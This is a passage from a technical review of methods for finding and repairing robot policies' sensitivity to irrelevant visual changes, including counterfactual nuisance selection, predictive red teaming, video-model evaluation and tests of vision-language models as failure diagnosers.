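DFA starts from a failed scene and edits it until the policy behaves properly. The method in *It's Not Just More Demos* (July 2026), counterfactual nuisance behaviour cloning (CFNBC), instead starts from scenes where the policy behaves properly and searches for edits that disturb its behaviour. It considers only *nuisances*, visual changes that don't affect the correct action.

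1. The program takes moments from a recorded demonstration and redraws each image with a nuisance, such as a new shadow. The robot and the task objects stay where they were.
2. It feeds the clean and the altered image to the policy and compares the two actions, $a^c$ and $a^n$. For candidate $i$, which covers a set of moments $\mathcal{T}_i$, the *action drift* is

$$d_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}_i|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_i}\big\|N(a^n_{i,t})-N(a^c_{i,t})\big\|_2,$$

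   where $N$ rescales each dimension of the action so that none dominates.
3. It also records how the actions changed, as a list of numbers $r_i$ that holds the average, spread, average size and largest size of the change in each dimension.
4. It chooses at most $K$ candidates as repair examples.
5. It fine-tunes the policy on the clean demonstrations and the chosen images, paired with the demonstrator's original actions. The chosen images count half as much in the loss.

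If the rescaled action changes by (0.3, 0.4) at one moment and (0, 0.1) at another, the drift is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Computing the drift requires no robot runs and no record of which runs succeeded.

Choosing the candidates with the most drift would waste the budget, since many of them disturb the policy in the same way. CFNBC therefore scores how alike two responses are with $A_{ij}=\exp(-\|r_i-r_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is 1 for identical responses and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant $\sigma$ is the median distance between candidates. From the whole pool $\mathcal{C}$, the program looks for the set

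$$\mathcal{R}_K=\arg\max_{|\mathcal{R}|\le K}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}w_i\max_{j\in\mathcal{R}}A_{ij}.$$

Every candidate in the pool should have something similar in the chosen set. The weights $w_i$ can be equal or grow with drift. The program adds one candidate at a time, and in the drift-weighted version it also multiplies each candidate's gain by that candidate's drift.

Suppose two distractors each make an arm swerve left, with drifts of 1.3 and 1.2 relative to the pool's average and a similarity of 0.9 to each other. A shadow makes the arm reach a little low, with a drift of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 to both swerves. The program picks the stronger swerve first. The other swerve would then add 1.2 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.144, and the shadow would add 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.225, so the program picks the shadow next. Ranking by drift alone would have picked the second swerve instead.

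The researchers tested CFNBC on two simulated tasks, passing a cube from one robot arm to the other and stacking a green cube on a yellow one. The passing policy learned from 50 clean demonstrations and the stacking policy from 200. In clean scenes they succeeded 96% and 90% of the time, but across 22 conditions with nuisances they averaged 30% and 32%. The nuisances changed the table and background, the lighting, nearby distractors or the surface under the cubes. Each type came in four strengths, and the other six conditions were mixtures.

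Drift was a good guide to which conditions caused failures. Its rank correlation with the failure rate was 0.88 for passing the cube and 0.95 for stacking. Processing tens of thousands of image pairs took about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The table gives average success after repair, with a budget of 20 candidates for passing and 30 for stacking. The "new" columns report tests with colours, shadows and distractors that the repair data did not contain.

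| Repair data | Passing, 22 conditions | Passing, new | Stacking, 22 conditions | Stacking, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2% | 32% | 4% |
| Random choice | 56% | 11% | 60% | 42% |
| Highest drift | 74% | 32% | 63% | 44% |
| CFNBC | 96% | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| 500 random candidates | 100% | 90% | 89% | 57% |

CFNBC made much better use of a small budget, most clearly in passing the cube. In stacking, its lead on new nuisances is slight, and with only three training runs per method, the researchers claim no statistical significance. They report a "response-diverse" version for one task and a drift-weighted version for the other, so it is unclear whether either version would do best on both tasks.

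In the last row, five hundred random candidates beat the careful selection in every case, and the extra images take almost no effort to generate in a simulator. Careful selection would be worthwhile if a person had to set up each scene and demonstrate in it. The researchers propose this use but have not tried it on a real robot.

One result counts against relying on a person's verbal answer, because someone can name the right kind of feature and still get a narrow repair. With the stacking policy, the researchers used the same budget of 30 examples, drawn at random from a single family of nuisances, as an operator might after deciding that distractors were the problem. Each of these repairs left at least one condition with no successes.

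Drift is an imperfect sign of a fault. A policy with two good ways to do a task may drift a lot just by switching between them, and a small drift can grow into a failure over a long run. The program also can't find a nuisance that nobody put in the pool.

### Searches on larger policies and real robots

*Predictive Red Teaming* tested a related search on a real arm. Its program edits photographs of the scene and measures how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images beyond a threshold distance. The researchers used more than 500 real trials to check the predictions for two policies under twelve changes. The rank correlations with actual success were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively, and the predicted rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points.

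For one policy, the program correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance far more than having a person stand close by. Success fell from about 65% to about 10% with the new height and hardly changed with the person there. But a policy should respond to the table's height, since the correct movement depends on it. The program detects that a scene is unfamiliar but doesn't determine whether the unfamiliar part is irrelevant to the task.

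Those policies learned a single skill, grasping. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* provides the best hardware evidence for large policies. Google DeepMind's researchers edited the first image of a scene, had a video model predict the next eight seconds, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For their strongest policy, the video model predicted that added toys would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle the most. The real trials broadly matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual success. That correlation is based on only a handful of conditions, so the ordering is more convincing than the exact figure. People still judged whether each generated run had succeeded.

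These results rank changes for a policy in general, but the owner of the glass mug wants to know what went wrong in one run. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) comes closer to answering that. Without rerunning the policy, it estimates how much the risk of failure would fall if one visual corruption disappeared. When several corruptions occurred together, its error was about a third that of leading vision-language models. The tests included a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot.

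Zhao and colleagues searched the widest space, in simulation, using 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, light and colours. An evolutionary algorithm proposes scenes, and a scene scores higher if it makes the policy fail often or produces an internal state unlike those from earlier scenes. With 3,200 runs per policy, the algorithm found hundreds of scenes that caused failures in policies that had succeeded at least 96% of the time in the original scenes. That is more than a person could find by hand. But the algorithm may change all 25 numbers at once, so it doesn't isolate the feature responsible for a failure. Someone would still have to undo the changes one at a time, as DFA's search for the smallest edit does.

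The search also kept the instruction fixed, but the instruction can cause the problem. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested GR00T-N1.6, a large policy that followed spatial instructions 100% of the time and instructions about the objects' meaning 5% of the time. The word "red" triggered a downward movement whatever was in the scene. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026) relies less on a fixed list of features, because a language model compares a navigation robot's successes with its failures and proposes measurable causes. A program keeps a proposed cause only if success differs enough between high and low values of that measure.

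### Asking a model what went wrong

People agree fairly well about why a robot failed. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers independently sorted 30 failed runs into detailed categories, using the video, the robot's recorded states and the positions of the objects. Their majority label matched the original label in 27 runs.

Vision-language models do much worse on a similar question. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four models classified the outcomes of 200 runs from each of three large policies. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best average, 51.6%, and no model exceeded about 63% on any policy. Gemini 3.1 often described a grasp when the gripper had touched nothing. The reviewers had different tasks and categories, so their 90% is not directly comparable with the models' 52%, but the gap is wide.

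Access to the policy's network has not removed the need for a person to identify the type of failure. The sparse-feature method's written notes were right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 failed runs of OpenVLA, about a third of those of $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, and 3 of 8 on the real arm. A simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. The researchers conclude that their list of concepts was too coarse to distinguish the failures.

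A wrong explanation can also stop a robot from attempting tasks it could do. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the gripper closed on air beside a drawer handle. The language model misdiagnosed the drawer as mechanically blocked, then abandoned a second task with the same drawer. Adding a log of sensor measurements, such as how far the jaws had closed, reduced the number of tasks the model wrongly classed as impossible from 19.5 to 8.5 out of 60, which is still about one in seven.

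Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, found that a model may encode the answer internally but still respond incorrectly. In their simulation, one robot arm turns a key while another pushes the door. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B which hand had acted too late, using three wordings of each question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one wording scored about 0.97 for both hands, but the medians were 0.50 for the hand with the key and 0.60 for the pushing hand. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.98 or more for both.

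They also identified a cause that no camera or passive sensor could reveal. If the key hand was late, the recordings couldn't show whether the push had also been too weak, because the lock's resistance was hidden. A robot can still repair such a failure by trying corrections. Correcting the timing or the force, and then both if that failed, opened the door within two tries in 297 of 386 cases, compared with 211 when the robot named a single cause and corrected it. The two-step method did as well as telling the robot the true cause.

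Most of these explanations describe an event, such as a missed grasp. The mug's owner would already have seen the crash and is asking about the glass. For that question, there is much better evidence for a test that changes the feature and measures the policy's response than for a model's account of a video.

### Producing the repair data

Once someone has decided which feature the policy should ignore, a program can do most of the rest. Image generators redraw existing demonstrations, and CFNBC chooses which to redraw. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three policies on the policies' own successes, which raised average success from 52% to 56%, from 61% to 79% and, for $\pi_{0.5}$, from 67% to 81%. These averages cover the original tasks and three sets of difficult scenes. On the original tasks alone, success fell by 2 to 7 points. In tests on a real arm, with 20 trials per task, the repaired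 $\pi_{0.5}$ moved to the right bowl more consistently, while the unrepaired one often went to the same wrong spots.

The strongest real-robot result still used new demonstrations. In the *Predictive Red Teaming* experiments, adding about an hour of data from each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst made it succeed 2 to 7 times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded 2 to 5 times as often in other lighting and background conditions for which no new data was added.

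Gerigk and colleagues use *task scrubbing*, which doesn't require naming features. It is a form of domain-adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict unwanted information from a policy's internal features while the policy is trained to prevent this. In simulation and on real robots, it often eliminated the visual shortcuts they had planted. As with augmentation, someone must decide which link is unwanted.

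### Whether the feature should matter

In CFNBC, the researchers decided which features were irrelevant to the task when they wrote the list of nuisances. The drift formula could not have decided this for them, because a policy that needs repair can have the same drift as one that doesn't. Suppose the user asks for the blue cup and the program turns the cup green. A policy that understood the request should change its action sharply. A policy that should fetch any cup but has come to rely on blue would change its action just as sharply, and only this second policy needs repair. Zhao and colleagues' program keeps the scene consistent with the instruction by moving objects back if a change would make "next to the plate" false, but it cannot account for wishes that the instruction leaves out.

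The argument for a person is that a method that receives only the policy, the scene and the instruction must give the same answer to both owners in the glass mug example, so it is wrong for one of them. If a share $p$ of owners wants the feature to matter, any such method is wrong at least a fraction $\min(p, 1-p)$ of the time.

The diagnosis may need little from a person, which is the argument for automating it. Language models can predict most ordinary preferences, and LGA's feature lists worked about as well without human editing as with it. The Gemini team used a language model to select scenes in which a robot could do harm. In one, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand, and in another it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. Hardly any owner would want the robot to ignore the hand or the scissors, so asking each of them would only add delay.

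People also make mistakes about relevance. When the goal depended on the changed feature, DFA's participants recognised this 79% of the time. If owners erred as often about their own wishes, a program that always sided with the majority would be right more often than they were wherever fewer than about one owner in five disagreed with the majority. Owners may err less often, but the study didn't measure this. A program that is right more often could still do more harm, because dropping a relevant feature is worse than keeping an irrelevant one.

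An experiment could measure how often owners and models disagree. Owners would choose the tasks for a large pretrained policy on a real robot at home. An automated search would find the features that change the policy's behaviour, so that the researchers did not pick cases with an obvious answer. After seeing a failed run and a successful one, each owner would say whether the feature should matter, and would answer again a week later. One language model would answer the same question from the instruction and the scene, and another would also have a record of the owner's past requests.

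The model's rate of disagreement with owners should be compared with how often owners change their own answers after a week. If owners reverse themselves 8% of the time and the model differs from them 10% of the time, asking them adds little. If the model differs 30% of the time, the owners are still needed. Measuring a disagreement rate of about 10% to within 3 points takes roughly 384 independent answers. If each owner gives ten answers with a correlation of 0.2 between them, it takes about 1,075 answers, or 108 owners. The researchers should then fine-tune one copy of the policy on the owners' answers and another on the model's, and have owners rate the results without knowing which is which. This step matters because an owner may change her mind when she watches the robot act on what she said.

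The same data would test PLGA's rule, under which the robot asks the user only when the language model's guesses are spread out. The test would measure the share of disagreements in which the model was confident, because the robot would never ask about those.
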